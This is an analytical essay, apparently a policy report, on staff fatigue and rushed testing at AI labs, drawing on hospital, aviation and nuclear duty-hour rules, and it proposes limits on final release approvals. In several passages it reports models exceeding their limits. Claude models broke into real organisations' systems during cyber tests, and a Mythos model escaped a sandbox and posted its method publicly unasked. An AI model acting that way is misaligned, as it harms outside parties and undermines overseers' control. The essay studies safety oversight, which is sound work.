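The last step is the most useful for catching misunderstandings, because the outgoing doctor hears what the other person has understood. When nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada introduced the method, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable injuries by 30 per cent, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. These figures compare the same programmes before and after the change, so other improvements during those months could have contributed.

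Getting people to keep using the method is harder than teaching it. The same paper cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers and found that most of the improvement lasted 18 months, but that readmissions and the other patient outcomes they measured did not change significantly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is less clear whether more experienced doctors would keep using the method.

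### Whether the trials vindicate flexible hours

Supporters of flexible hours rely mainly on FIRST and iCOMPARE. Reviewing iCOMPARE for other physicians in JournalFeed's *iCOMPARE RCT*, Thomas Davis asked what good the limits are if they make neither patients safer nor residents' lives better. His point about residents' lives is doubtful, given how the interns in both trials felt about their rest or their training, but his point about patient safety has more support. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* argues that researchers should separate potential errors from deaths and actual injuries. By that standard, the two national trials count for more than the Boston trial, which found fewer errors but no clear reduction in harm.

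Limits on hours also have ongoing drawbacks. Emergency medicine educators complain in *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards* that logging hours takes staff time and encourages a "clock punching" attitude. Residents may stay late for a very sick patient, but having to document every exception makes staying feel like a punishment.

Critics reply that the national trials were supposed to test the effects of sleep but barely changed how much residents slept. A difference of ten minutes a day is unlikely to show up in death rates, whatever effect sleep has on judgement. Landrigan and colleagues add that neither trial specified how hospitals should shorten shifts, that FIRST did not record workload, and that iCOMPARE may have been too small to detect a difference in deaths. They also point out that most first-year surgical residents spend little of their time in the operating room.

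The critics are right that a ten-minute difference in sleep makes iCOMPARE a poor test of whether fatigue harms patients. It is a much better test of the 2011 rule as hospitals applied it, and on that question the supporters of flexible hours have a good case. But the small change in sleep cannot explain the result of ROSTERS, where shorter shifts gave residents over half an hour more sleep a day and still led to more errors. To defend shorter shifts against that result, the critics have to attribute the errors to workload.

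Newer reviews have not resolved the dispute. Daitch and colleagues combined 108 studies published up to January 2024, including eight randomised trials. The trials showed no significant effect on deaths within 30 days (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05). Pooled studies of shifts of 16 hours or less showed 16 per cent lower odds of death. But most of those studies were observational, and many compared hospitals before and after a rule change, when treatment may also have been improving. The apparent benefit in non-surgical specialties disappeared when the reviewers excluded studies longer than five years.

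The trials deserve more weight, although the reviewers rated seven of the eight at high risk of bias, partly because participants and assessors often knew who was on which schedule. The reviewers conclude that shorter shifts help residents without worsening patients' outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with ROSTERS. *Learning Out of Hours*, a 2026 review of junior doctors' night and weekend work, is more cautious and says that the effects of fatigue and workload on training are hard to separate from those of other features of a hospital.

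### A claim that a trial could test

The results of the four trials are consistent with the hypothesis that cutting hours reduces errors only if the work per person does not rise and information is passed on at handover. In the Boston trial, work per person did not rise and errors fell. Work per person rose in most of the ROSTERS units, and errors rose on average. The national trials changed sleep so little that they provide almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

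The hypothesis came after the results, so it needs its own trial. Researchers could randomly assign units to long or short shifts, and separately to a fixed number of doctors or enough extra doctors to keep each doctor's workload constant. If the hypothesis is right, short shifts should reduce errors only in the units with extra doctors. If errors also fell where each doctor had more patients, the workload condition would be wrong. If errors fell in neither group, the idea that shorter hours prevent errors would itself be in doubt. The handover condition has weaker support, because errors in Boston fell despite poor handovers. Testing it would also require randomly assigning a handover method such as I-PASS.

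Hospitals don't always keep shorter shifts long enough to find out whether they work. In 2023 Israel began a pilot of 19- to 21-hour shifts in some departments of its outlying hospitals. Daitch and colleagues cite reports that some of the hospitals went back to 24-hour shifts because they lacked the staff, money and supervisors to sustain the shorter ones.

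## Reports of long hours and short testing times at AI labs

The public evidence about AI labs is mostly interviews with staff and the labs' own reports on what went wrong, whereas hospital researchers could follow doctors at work and count their errors. The interviews leave little doubt that some people at the leading labs work very long hours. There is much less evidence about the people who test models or approve releases. When Anthropic explained its most serious incidents of 2026, it blamed misunderstandings, hurried analysis and weak checks, not tiredness.

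### Reported working hours

In August 2026, the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026), some OpenAI and Anthropic employees said major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. One former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025.

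The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* describes the same interviews slightly differently, reporting that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. The 90-hour figure could describe a single extreme week, which most people can recover from with a few long nights of sleep, but a month of such weeks would leave no time for that sleep.

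TechSpot describes only four interviewees individually: the former OpenAI employee, one current and one former employee of Meta, and Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026. It doesn't identify any of them as someone who evaluates safety or approves releases. The former Meta employee, who spoke about teams that build AI systems and measure how well models do human jobs, comes closest to those roles. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

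In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Some of these executives, as at OpenAI, approve releases, but a range for the whole group doesn't show how long any one approver had been working before a decision. According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, executives and researchers told the Journal that they saw their work as key to a pivotal moment in history. People who feel that way may not want a cap on their hours and may be slow to report that they are tired.

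Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped OpenAI build its programming tool Codex in seven weeks in 2025, gave the most detailed account of one person's hours. According to Gizmodo, he recalled being up until 11 or midnight on most nights and getting up at 5:30 with a newborn baby. That left at most six and a half hours in bed, close to the six hours a night that steadily impaired volunteers in Hans Van Dongen's two-week study. He also worked most weekends. A limit on working hours would have helped only partly, since the baby would still have woken him. His work was also product development rather than safety testing.

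Some smaller companies openly expect long hours. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed ‘996’ work model*, describes firms that want employees to work 72 hours a week, in six 12-hour days. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI startups. Startups like these rarely build the most powerful models, so their hours are weak evidence about the release decisions at issue here.

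None of these accounts measures sleep. The next table shows how much time each working week leaves for everything else if a person spreads the work evenly over seven days and sleeps eight hours a night.

| Hours of work a week | Hours of work a day | Hours left after work and sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (US cap on a pilot's flight duty) | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 70 (former OpenAI employee, most weeks) | 10.0 | 6.0 |
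| 80 (US cap for medical residents) | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| 90 (some sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic) | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 (top of the Wall Street Journal's range) | 14.3 | 1.7 |

Someone who works 70 hours a week can still get a full night's sleep. At 90 hours, a full night's sleep leaves about three hours a day for meals, travel, family and everything else, and most people would probably give up some sleep. But interns in the iCOMPARE trial, who worked under the 80-hour cap, slept almost seven hours a day on average. Reports of 90-hour weeks make sleep loss likely at some labs during sprints, but they don't show how much sleep anyone lost.

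### Stress at the UK AI Security Institute

The best evidence about safety evaluators comes from outside the labs. The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests AI companies' models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they tried again with a custom algorithm.

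On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave for mental health difficulties or received professional counselling. Four people with knowledge of the matter linked the difficulties partly to repeated rounds of intense testing before new models came out, and also to the speed at which AI was improving and spreading. 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), summarised the report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

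The report at least concerns the right kind of staff, but it describes distress, which is closer to burnout than to fatigue. Someone who lies awake worrying about AI will also be tired, but limiting their working hours won't stop the worrying. It is also hard to tell how common the problem is, because the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and "several" could be an ordinary number for a workplace of that size.

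The institute sells no products, and on its recruitment page it promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". If its evaluators are under strain before launches anyway, a likely reason is that the labs choose the launch dates.

Executives at AI companies have also stepped back because of their health. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving her post, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article. She cited long-term stress and said she could no longer keep up the pace required at a startup. The other executives in the article had specific illnesses, such as Lyme disease, so their departures are poor evidence about working hours.

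### How long the tests take

Complaints about short testing times go back at least to 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

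Public information about testing times in 2026 is less direct. The AI Security Institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model in April, six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testing may have taken longer than six days, because the institute could have had the model before the announcement. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* cites a Financial Times report that the institute had no access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. Without that access, even well-rested evaluators could not have found problems in time to affect the release.

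Labs have also been adding tests, which leaves less time for each one unless they also add staff, automation or testing days. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has since added others, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models behaved as intended. After the incidents of summer 2026, the company added three more scenarios to its standard pre-release checks.

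Some tests have a minimum length that extra effort cannot reduce. In the cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong in 2026, a model worked for between 10 and 34 hours on a single attempt. If evaluators have five days and discover at the end of the fourth that a tool was broken, they cannot repeat a 34-hour run in the 24 hours they have left, even if they work through the night.

Reading the results also takes time. One of those attempts contained about 1,880 actions by the model, and an evaluator who spent one minute on each would need about 31 hours to read them all.

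Anthropic therefore leaves most of this reading to AI. To look for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million records and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This spares people much of the dull reading, which is probably the kind of work that sleep loss harms most. People still have to design the search and judge the results.

### The causes Anthropic names

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a sealed environment. They had been told they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

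Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. It said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both companies could also have read the records more thoroughly.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same company, and nobody noticed the open connection until July. One person's exhaustion on a single night is therefore unlikely to explain why it was missed. A team that was tired for months might miss a fault for that long, but so might a rested team in which everyone assumed that someone else had checked.

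A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a problem that looks more like fatigue. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for human reviewers to check. The reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed these warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

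Tired people do worse at long, repetitive checking, so sleep loss could have contributed. But even rested reviewers start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, and a growing backlog gives them a reason to close cases quickly. Anthropic's remedies are stricter criteria for dismissing a warning and more precise monitors. Anthropic doesn't mention how long the reviewers had been working.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those environments only after the problems were fixed. This suggests that earlier checks were too hurried, but Anthropic also rebuilt its review process at the time, which may have helped it find the problems as much as the extra weeks did.

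The September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, corrects a mistake in the July report. Anthropic started its search on 23 July, found the three incidents on 24 July and published its account on 30 July. In that account, it concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic says its wish to disclose the incidents promptly constrained the first analysis.

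In this case, people reached a wrong conclusion because they had too little time. Anthropic had set its own deadline in order to be open, so time pressure doesn't always come from a product launch.

The September report also describes a release decision that Anthropic regrets. The company trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the incidents. Only one version's training included exercises that teach a model to accept failure instead of working around a legitimate obstacle. Staff were unsure how good these exercises were, and some weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy.

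The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The account uses "we" throughout, so it isn't clear who made the final decision or how long they had to make it.

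Anthropic doesn't mention tired staff or working hours in its July and August reports or in the lessons it draws in September, but this is weak evidence that everyone was rested. The NTSB learned how little the Colgan pilots had slept only because its investigators checked. Anthropic's reports are mainly about the models and the test environments. The company says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", a practice of looking for faults in the system instead of punishing individuals. Investigators can follow that practice and still ask staff when they last slept.

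METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is well placed to ask about long hours and short testing times. Anthropic agreed to let it investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

### Tired people, too little time or pressure to ship

A lab can make a bad release decision in at least three ways. A tired evaluator may misread a result that a rested one would have understood. A team with too little time may skip a test. Or the team may run the test and understand the result, but the lab releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch or customers are waiting.

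The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 fits the last of these best. Staff had run the tests and seen the slightly worse scores, then gave more weight to what users would like. Poor information also played a large part, since nobody knew how much the missing exercises mattered. Without a record of anyone's sleep, there is no reason to prefer fatigue as an explanation. Some experiments suggest that people who are short of sleep give less weight to new evidence, but almost any mistake is consistent with fatigue, which was the weakness in Deborah Hersman's standard for accident reports.

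Lab employees who publicly criticise their employers also tend to talk about the race between companies. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race", according to Fortune (2026). In the same week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier.

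*AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report that by November many employees of both companies believed their most capable internal models were too unsafe to release. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These employees have noticed the danger but disagree about what to do. More sleep might make their discussions more civil, but it wouldn't remove the commercial reasons to release the models.

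There is a strong case that time and pressure matter more than tiredness. If a lab guaranteed every evaluator and approver eight hours' sleep and changed nothing else, it would still have the same launch date, unfinished tests and competitors.

People meet short deadlines by working long hours. If a set of tests needs 600 hours of skilled work and only six people can do it, each of them has to work 100 hours to finish in a week. At 60 hours a week, they would need almost 12 days. A manager who allows one week has in effect accepted either exhausted evaluators or missing tests. French-Owen gave a similar reason for his own team's hours, saying that they pushed hard "because every week counted".

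On this view, tiredness is one way a short deadline does harm. That seems right, and it means that evidence of rushed testing is also some evidence of fatigue. But rushed testing and fatigue are not necessarily equally good targets for a rule. Extra days would let the six evaluators both finish their tests and sleep, which a cap on hours alone would not. Extra days might not help, though, if the lab fills them with more tests and the evaluators keep working 100 hours a week.

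Limited time and pressure probably matter more than fatigue, but the public record is likely to exaggerate the difference. A skipped test leaves an obvious gap, and a dispute over a release leaves people willing to talk to journalists, but a result that someone misread because they were tired looks like any other until a colleague repeats the work.

### Existing rest policies

OpenAI made its staff take a week off in 2025, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. A week off gives people a chance to catch up on sleep after a sprint, but it doesn't improve the decisions they already made while tired.

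The AI Security Institute advertises at least 25 days of annual leave, public holidays and flexible working. Britain's Working Time Regulations also give its staff some protection, limiting most employees to an average of 48 hours a week, unless they agree to opt out, and entitling them to 11 hours of rest a day. The average normally covers 17 weeks, so two weeks of 70 hours and fifteen of 40 would average 43.5 hours and comply with the 48-hour limit. US federal law, by contrast, has no general limit on adults' weekly working hours.

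After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers must isolate the test environment, try to break out of it themselves beforehand, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it throughout. The list includes no limit on evaluators' hours and no procedure for someone who is too tired to supervise a test, although it calls for "close human supervision" while a model tries to escape.

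The larger changes that Anthropic has made or supported are about speed. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Some of its senior leaders and many employees later signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. A slower pace or a compulsory waiting period before a lab uses a new model would ease deadline pressure, which could reduce fatigue without anyone having to count hours.

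Non-punitive reporting would be harder to introduce. The former OpenAI employee described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. An evaluator who expects such a review has even more reason not to report fatigue than Colgan's pilots had.

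## Duty limits for people who approve releases and run safety evaluations

Airline-style limits on every working day would work poorly at AI labs. Much of the work has no clear start or end, and if the launch date stays fixed, shorter hours leave less time for testing. A narrower rule that only stops people from giving final approval when they are likely to be tired avoids most of these problems and would usually delay approval by no more than a night.

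### Flights and release decisions

An airline can count a pilot's hours because a flight has a reporting time, a named crew and a clear end. The boundaries of a release decision are much less clear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes one that took weeks. Staff tested an early version for 24 hours and then, on 24 February, opened it to general internal use. They kept testing later versions while colleagues used the model. Anthropic announced it in April and released it only to a small number of partners.

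A duty limit on "the release decision" would have to specify which of those steps it covers, and the public release isn't always the riskiest. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a closed computer. The model did so, then posted its method on public websites without being asked.

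Another difference is that approvers, unlike pilots, can do their work from home. Closing the office at night would not stop an approver from reading a risk assessment in bed at 1 a.m. and agreeing to it by message.

A release decision can wait until the morning, which is the most helpful difference from aviation. AI companies can postpone even large training runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

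Part 117 lets a crew exceed any limit if they must do so to land. An approver rarely has to keep working past a limit, so a lab could be stricter than an airline about when someone may make a decision and more relaxed about the hours they work before and after it.

### Approvers, evaluators and on-call staff

Approvers need to be alert when they decide whether to approve a release. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "ultimate determination" of how a new model changes the company's published risk analysis. Under a weekly cap, someone in that job would have to count hours spent on budgets and hiring, but the cap would do little to ensure that they were alert when making that decision.

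Evaluators make many small judgements over days or weeks, so long hours probably damage their work more than that of the people who approve releases. For Mythos Preview, experts read hundreds or thousands of records of the model's behaviour, and assessing whether it behaved as intended took many hundreds of hours. But the hospital trials suggest that a cap can backfire when each person has more to do, so a lab should cap evaluators' hours only if it also hires more of them or delays the launch. A lab could start more modestly by guaranteeing evaluators a break each night.

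On-call incident staff have the job most like a pilot's. When a model misbehaves or an attacker gets in, they may have to act at 3 a.m., few people are available, and waiting can do harm. Fixed shifts with a maximum length would work better for them than for approvers or evaluators.

A lab can also rely less on the person it wakes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for training its most capable models. One is that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). This covers an engineer who sleeps through the alert, but not one who acknowledges it and goes back to sleep. To deal with that, a lab could let one tired person pause a run but require a second person to agree before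 it continues.

### A 90-hour week under the airline limits

Suppose an evaluator works from 9 a.m. to midnight, Monday to Saturday. That is 90 hours, roughly what some OpenAI and Anthropic staff reported for the busiest sprints. The table compares this schedule with the limits for a pilot who starts duty at 9 a.m. and flies one or two flights.

| Part 117 limit | Pilot | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
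| Longest duty period | 14 hours | 15 hours | Fails |
| Shortest rest before the next one | 10 hours | 9 hours | Fails |
| Most duty in a week | 60 hours | 90 hours | Fails |
| Longest break in the week, at least | 30 hours | 33 hours | Passes |

The 15-hour day is the least serious failure, because Part 117 would allow one after an unexpected delay, though not six in a row. The nine hours off overnight matter more. Someone who sleeps for eight of them has one left to commute both ways, shower and eat breakfast, so they will probably sleep less. An evaluator who got up at 8 a.m. has also been awake for 16 hours by midnight.

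The weekly cap would end the pilot's week at midnight on Thursday, but the comparison is loose because the eCFR text counts "flight duty period hours", which exclude most office work and training. Suppose the evaluator did ordinary research on Monday and Tuesday and ran safety tests on the other four days. If the cap counted only testing days, the week would total 60 hours and be within the limit, although the evaluator would be just as tired.

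The rest requirement and the weekly break are fairer comparisons because a pilot must be free of all work during both. ALPA's *14 CFR 117.25* requires a weekly break of 30 consecutive hours "free from all duty". The evaluator's Sunday meets that standard, but it comes after six short nights and too late to help with Saturday's decisions.

Six days from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. would satisfy all four limits, so the airline rule leaves room for a hard week.

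### Limits for nuclear plant staff

Aviation offers little precedent for limits on desk staff. In *Not Just Fatigue*, an article for EASA about a fictional airline, Franklin (2025) notes that staff other than pilots and cabin crew generally have no specific limits on their hours beyond EU working-time law. Air traffic controllers have limits, but they also work in live operations. A better precedent is the US rule for nuclear power plants, Subpart I of 10 CFR Part 26, which covers people who work in shifts, often on equipment that is shut down.

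The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued guidelines on plant workers' hours in 1982, suggesting shifts of at most 16 hours with at least eight hours between them. Lochbaum (2017), in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue*, points out that nobody could enforce them. In 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reported on overtime problems in the industry, but the NRC did not issue binding limits until 2008. An AI lab that announces voluntary limits today would be at about the same stage as the nuclear industry in 1982, when its limits were not binding.

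The next table applies the limits in the eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, as they stood in July 2026, to the same 90-hour week.

| Nuclear limit | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours of work in any 24 | 15 hours | Passes |
| 26 hours in any 48 | 30 hours | Fails |
| 72 hours in any 7 days | 90 hours | Fails |
| 10-hour break between shifts | 9 hours | Fails |
| 34-hour break in any 9 days | 33 hours | Fails |
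| Average of 54 hours a week over up to six weeks | 90 hours in one week | Depends on the other weeks |

Unlike the airline cap, the nuclear limits count nearly all the work a person does for the plant, including meetings and training. This makes them a better match for a lab, where people move between tasks all day.

The 54-hour average is an alternative to an older requirement for a minimum number of days off, which varied with the job and the length of the shift. The NRC (2011) added it because the days-off requirement had proved too complex and inflexible. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked to average the hours over a calendar quarter, but the NRC allowed six weeks at most. The shorter period leaves less room for a long sprint. A six-week average permits three weeks of 72 hours if the other three are 36 hours each. A 13-week average would permit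 six weeks of 72 hours in a row, followed by seven of about 38 and a half.

The nuclear equivalent of a sprint is an outage, when a reactor shuts down for refuelling and repairs. For the first 60 days, staff working on the outage are exempt from the 54-hour average. The 72-hour weekly limit and the ten-hour break still apply, and reactor operators must have at least three days off in every 15. A lab could do the same for a launch, relaxing the average but keeping a minimum amount of time for sleep.

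### Who the nuclear limits leave out

The limits apply only to workers whose duties "directly affect safety and security", in the words of an NRC guide to the rule. UCS's *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why the limits don't cover engineers. A tired engineer might miscalculate the load on an emergency generator, but a second engineer must check the calculation independently and a third person must approve it. Operators, maintenance workers and guards are covered because their mistakes can do harm before anyone catches them.

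This is a strong argument against limiting evaluators' hours because, like the engineers, they have others to check their work. A colleague can rerun a test, and a committee reads the report. But the argument depends on a real check. The second engineer redoes the calculation, while a release committee usually works from the evaluators' summary. Release judgements are also becoming harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Mythos Preview that it relies increasingly on "subjective judgments" about what its models can do, because they now get top marks on many of its clearest tests.

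The same reasoning supports a duty limit for the final approver. Nobody checks the approver's decision before it takes effect, so in this respect the approver is more like a reactor operator than an engineer.

### When a plant may exceed the limits

A plant can waive its limits to deal with a condition that threatens safety. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* gives the example of important equipment that takes more than a day to repair. Four people work in pairs on alternating 12-hour shifts, and all will go over a limit. A shift manager decides once that the repair justifies a waiver, but someone must then assess each worker for fatigue no more than four hours before every shift. The plant must also report its waivers to the NRC each year, according to the eCFR.

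A lab could adopt the same test. An urgent fix for a safeguard that attackers can bypass would qualify, and someone might have to approve it at 4 a.m. Meeting a launch date would not qualify, because delaying a launch by a day makes nothing less safe.

The NRC has also granted exemptions for other reasons. In April 2020, during the pandemic, *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers* reported that the NRC was letting six plants use 12-hour shifts for up to 14 days in a row, or 84 hours a week. In January 2026, the NRC let the Palisades plant apply the looser outage limits to some staff for 60 days, even though the usual conditions for those limits did not hold. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*, a summary of the exemption notice, lists avoiding extra costs and delays among the benefits. A lab that polices itself will be tempted to make more exceptions than the NRC, which has inspectors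 and binding rules.

### What working-time law already requires

American law would let a lab schedule the 90-hour week, though the lab could set limits of its own. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires only overtime pay after 40 hours. It exempts many salaried executives, professionals and computer specialists even from that, and employers don't have to record exempt employees' hours. Most approvers and evaluators at US labs probably fall into these groups, so the lab pays them nothing more for extra hours and may have no record of those hours.

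The EU's Working Time Directive would forbid much of the same week. It requires 11 hours of daily rest, as Britain's regulations do, but the evaluator gets only nine. It also normally requires 35 consecutive hours off each week, two more than the evaluator gets with Sunday off. The 48-hour weekly limit is easier to meet because it too is usually an average over about 17 weeks. An evaluator who worked 90 hours in one week could still work about 45 hours in each of the other 16.

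Two exceptions weaken the directive. Countries may let individual workers opt out of the 48-hour weekly average, as Britain does, but not out of nightly rest. They may also exempt senior managers and others who control their own time, an exemption that could cover many approvers. European law therefore protects evaluators fairly well but may not protect approvers.

Whether time on call at home counts as work is less settled. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did for a Belgian firefighter who had to reach the station within eight minutes. An engineer who can answer an alert from a laptop usually has much more freedom, so most of the engineer's waiting time would probably not count.

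### A narrow rule for final approvals

A lab could start with three conditions for final approval, applied to both a model's public release and its first general use inside the company.

1. Nobody approves between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. by their own body clock, or after more than 16 hours awake.
2. A second approver must also agree, and must have had at least ten hours off work on each of the past seven nights.
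3. At least 12 hours, including a night, must pass between the last test result and the decision.

These conditions restrict only agreement. Anyone with the power to refuse or halt a release could still do so at any hour, however tired.

The 16-hour figure in the first condition is a judgement call. It is just below the 17 to 19 hours awake at which volunteers' test results matched those of people who had been drinking. A lab could reasonably choose 18 hours instead, because the clearest harm to judgement appeared only after people had been awake much longer.

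The body clock matters because approvers travel. An executive who flew from London to San Francisco and landed that afternoon would be in the circadian low at a 7 p.m. meeting, because it would be 3 a.m. in London. Everyone else would find the meeting only slightly late.

The second condition addresses cumulative fatigue, which the first would miss. Someone who has slept five hours a night for two weeks can get up at 7 a.m., approve a release at 10 a.m. and still be 13 hours within the limit on time awake. A colleague who stayed out of the sprint is much less likely to be that short of sleep.

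Suppose, for illustration, that an approver misses a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time when rested and 30 per cent when tired. If two approvers judge independently, both miss it 9 per cent of the time when both are tired, 6 per cent when one is rested, and 4 per cent when both are rested. Resting just one of them therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement. In reality their judgements would not be fully independent, because they would read the same report. If it failed to mention a broken tool, both might miss the flaw however well they had slept.

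OpenAI's September guidelines already include something similar for training runs. 卜 reports that someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the team responsible for the run has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If OpenAI did the same for releases, it would need only to make sure at least one person with a veto was rested.

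### Waiting periods

The 12-hour wait gives approvers a chance to sleep after seeing the last result and before deciding. If that result arrived at 9:40 p.m. on Thursday and the committee wanted to decide at 11:30 that night, it could not approve the release until 9:40 a.m. on Friday.

If another result came in at 8 a.m. on Friday, the clock would restart, and because the wait must include a night, the decision would move to Saturday. This gives people time to think about late surprises. Anthropic, for example, found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. But restarting the clock also gives a team a reason to skip an extra test. The lab would have to set the list of required tests beforehand, and perhaps restart the clock only for results that could change the decision.

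Delaying a release does not guarantee enough time for testing. Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview for 24 hours while a team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block. Anthropic later concluded that the 24-hour window had encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model.

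For the people involved, a day like that may be more like a short burst of intense work than a pause. Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise for future models, with practice runs beforehand. Leaving a night between the end of the tests and the leaders' review would make the exercise more useful, although rest would not have revealed behaviour that the tests didn't look for.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a longer wait with a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities. He called this an experiment and a first step towards preventing AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

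The 14-day wait restricts how Anthropic uses a model but not when anyone approves its release, so evaluators could work through all 14 nights without breaking it. It may still ease the pressure on them a little, because researchers waiting to use the new model could no longer gain by hurrying the tests. It also shows that a lab is willing to commit publicly to a fixed wait that starts from a definite event.

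Critics of the 14-day wait mostly think it is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even over six generations of models, it would add only 84 days before AI escaped human control. That is a serious complaint about a measure meant to slow AI development, but it doesn't apply to a wait meant to let an approver sleep, because one night is usually enough for that.

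### Objections from inside a lab

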